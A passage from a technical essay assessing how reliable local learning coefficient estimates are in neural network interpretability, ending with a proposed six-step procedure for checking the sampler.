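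Over a large part of training, the two measures had a nearly perfect linear relation (R² = 0.98). Since rounding involves no sampling, this is good evidence that the estimates contain real information at this scale. It is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because the relation would still be linear if every estimate were ten times too low. Both measures also rise during training, so a common trend accounts for part of the agreement, and the fit leaves out some checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues say their main limitations are the sensitivity to settings and the probable gap between estimated and true values.

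The existing measurements cover whole networks on one data distribution, but the method would be easy to apply to other data. One could round the weights and record the loss on code and on the Pile, using only forward passes. Rounding errors are about as likely to go up as down, so the effect of any slope in the loss would largely cancel out. If a network's data-refined LLC were lower on code than on the Pile, but the network needed equally fine rounding on both, the low estimate would be suspect.

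An informal study posted online in 2026 was more critical. It trained the toy model of superposition from 20 random starting points and looked for a sudden jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix, from about 1.81 to 2. Only about a quarter of the runs had a clean plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen times. But when the data were so dense that no transition occurred, the LLC drifted about three times as much over training as at the standard setting. The useful features also appeared long before the jump, whereas the LLC changed at the jump.

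These results are a good reason not to treat every change in the LLC as the formation of a mechanism. They do not show that the LLC fails to measure complexity, since a network can become more complex gradually. The threefold difference is also hard to interpret because the study changed the data along with the outcome. In denser data each feature is active more often, which increases the curvatures, and this alone can raise the estimates. The study is a single informal piece of work that tested only the ordinary LLC in a tiny model. Its warning about relying on one training run still applies to the data-refined results on the two induction heads, which come from one run.

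### A checking procedure

The following steps begin with those that take the least work. Published studies have carried out some of them, mostly on the training distribution, and the rest are proposed here.

1. **Measure the gradient on q′ at w\*, for the free weights only.** This shows whether the definition applies before any sampling. Noise makes a measured gradient look longer than it is, so compute it on two separate samples and take the dot product of the results, which on average equals ‖g‖². If (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ is not small compared with the estimate, relabel the inputs with the checkpoint's own predictions. Ji and colleagues have used this relabelling. Using the gradient as a test is a proposal.

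2. **Inspect the losses along each chain.** They should rise from the loss at w* and level off. A steady fall below the starting value suggests a slope, a sudden drop suggests an escape to another minimum, and spikes suggest that the steps are too large. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses such traces to decide how many early steps to discard, in that case 2,500 out of 4,000. Lau and colleagues also calculated how often an exact version of the sampler would have accepted each step, since a low rate is a sign of instability. Repeating the estimate with half the step size on every dataset is a proposal.

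3. **Use the same settings on every dataset, then vary them.** If γ or nβ differs between datasets, the estimates can differ even if the loss is identical. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) shows how widely the settings can vary, with step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 across its experiments. Wang and colleagues used the same settings for code and the Pile. But shared settings can work on one dataset and fail on another, just as settings that work at the end of training can make chains diverge earlier, according to *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Hoogland and colleagues. They swept the settings on the training data. Sweeping nβ and γ separately on each evaluation dataset is a proposal. Lower values of γ need longer chains, because a flat direction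 takes about 2/(ηγ) steps to settle: 10 steps at γ = 200 and η = 0.001, but 2,000 at γ = 1.

4. **Repeat with new noise, new samples of text and new training runs.** Each of these reveals a different source of variation. Hoogland and colleagues used the same sequence of random noise at every checkpoint, which makes the curves smoother. The same device would help in comparing two datasets, because much of the noise cancels in the difference. But a smooth curve obtained this way says little about its own error, so the whole comparison needs repeating with other sequences. When drawing new samples, draw whole texts, because tokens from one text are not independent. Several studies have repeated their measurements over training runs, while resampling the evaluation texts for the data-refined LLC is a proposal.

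5. **Compare with an untrained network and with inputs of matched variety.** If an untrained network gives the same difference between two datasets, the difference does not depend on anything the network learned. An untrained network is far from any minimum, so this comparison needs the checkpoint's own predictions as targets for both networks. A second comparison uses the same texts with their tokens shuffled, which keeps the token frequencies but destroys the order. If a head's coefficient is equally low on the shuffled texts, a limited vocabulary may be the reason. Shuffling also changes what the network computes, so it is worth checking as well how many dimensions the head's input vectors cover on each dataset. All of these comparisons are proposals.

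6. **Ablate the component on the same data.** Ablation involves no sampling, so it does not share the sampler's errors, and it separates unused components from essential ones whose weights have a lot of freedom. Ji and colleagues did this on bracket strings. For the two induction heads on code, it is still a proposal.
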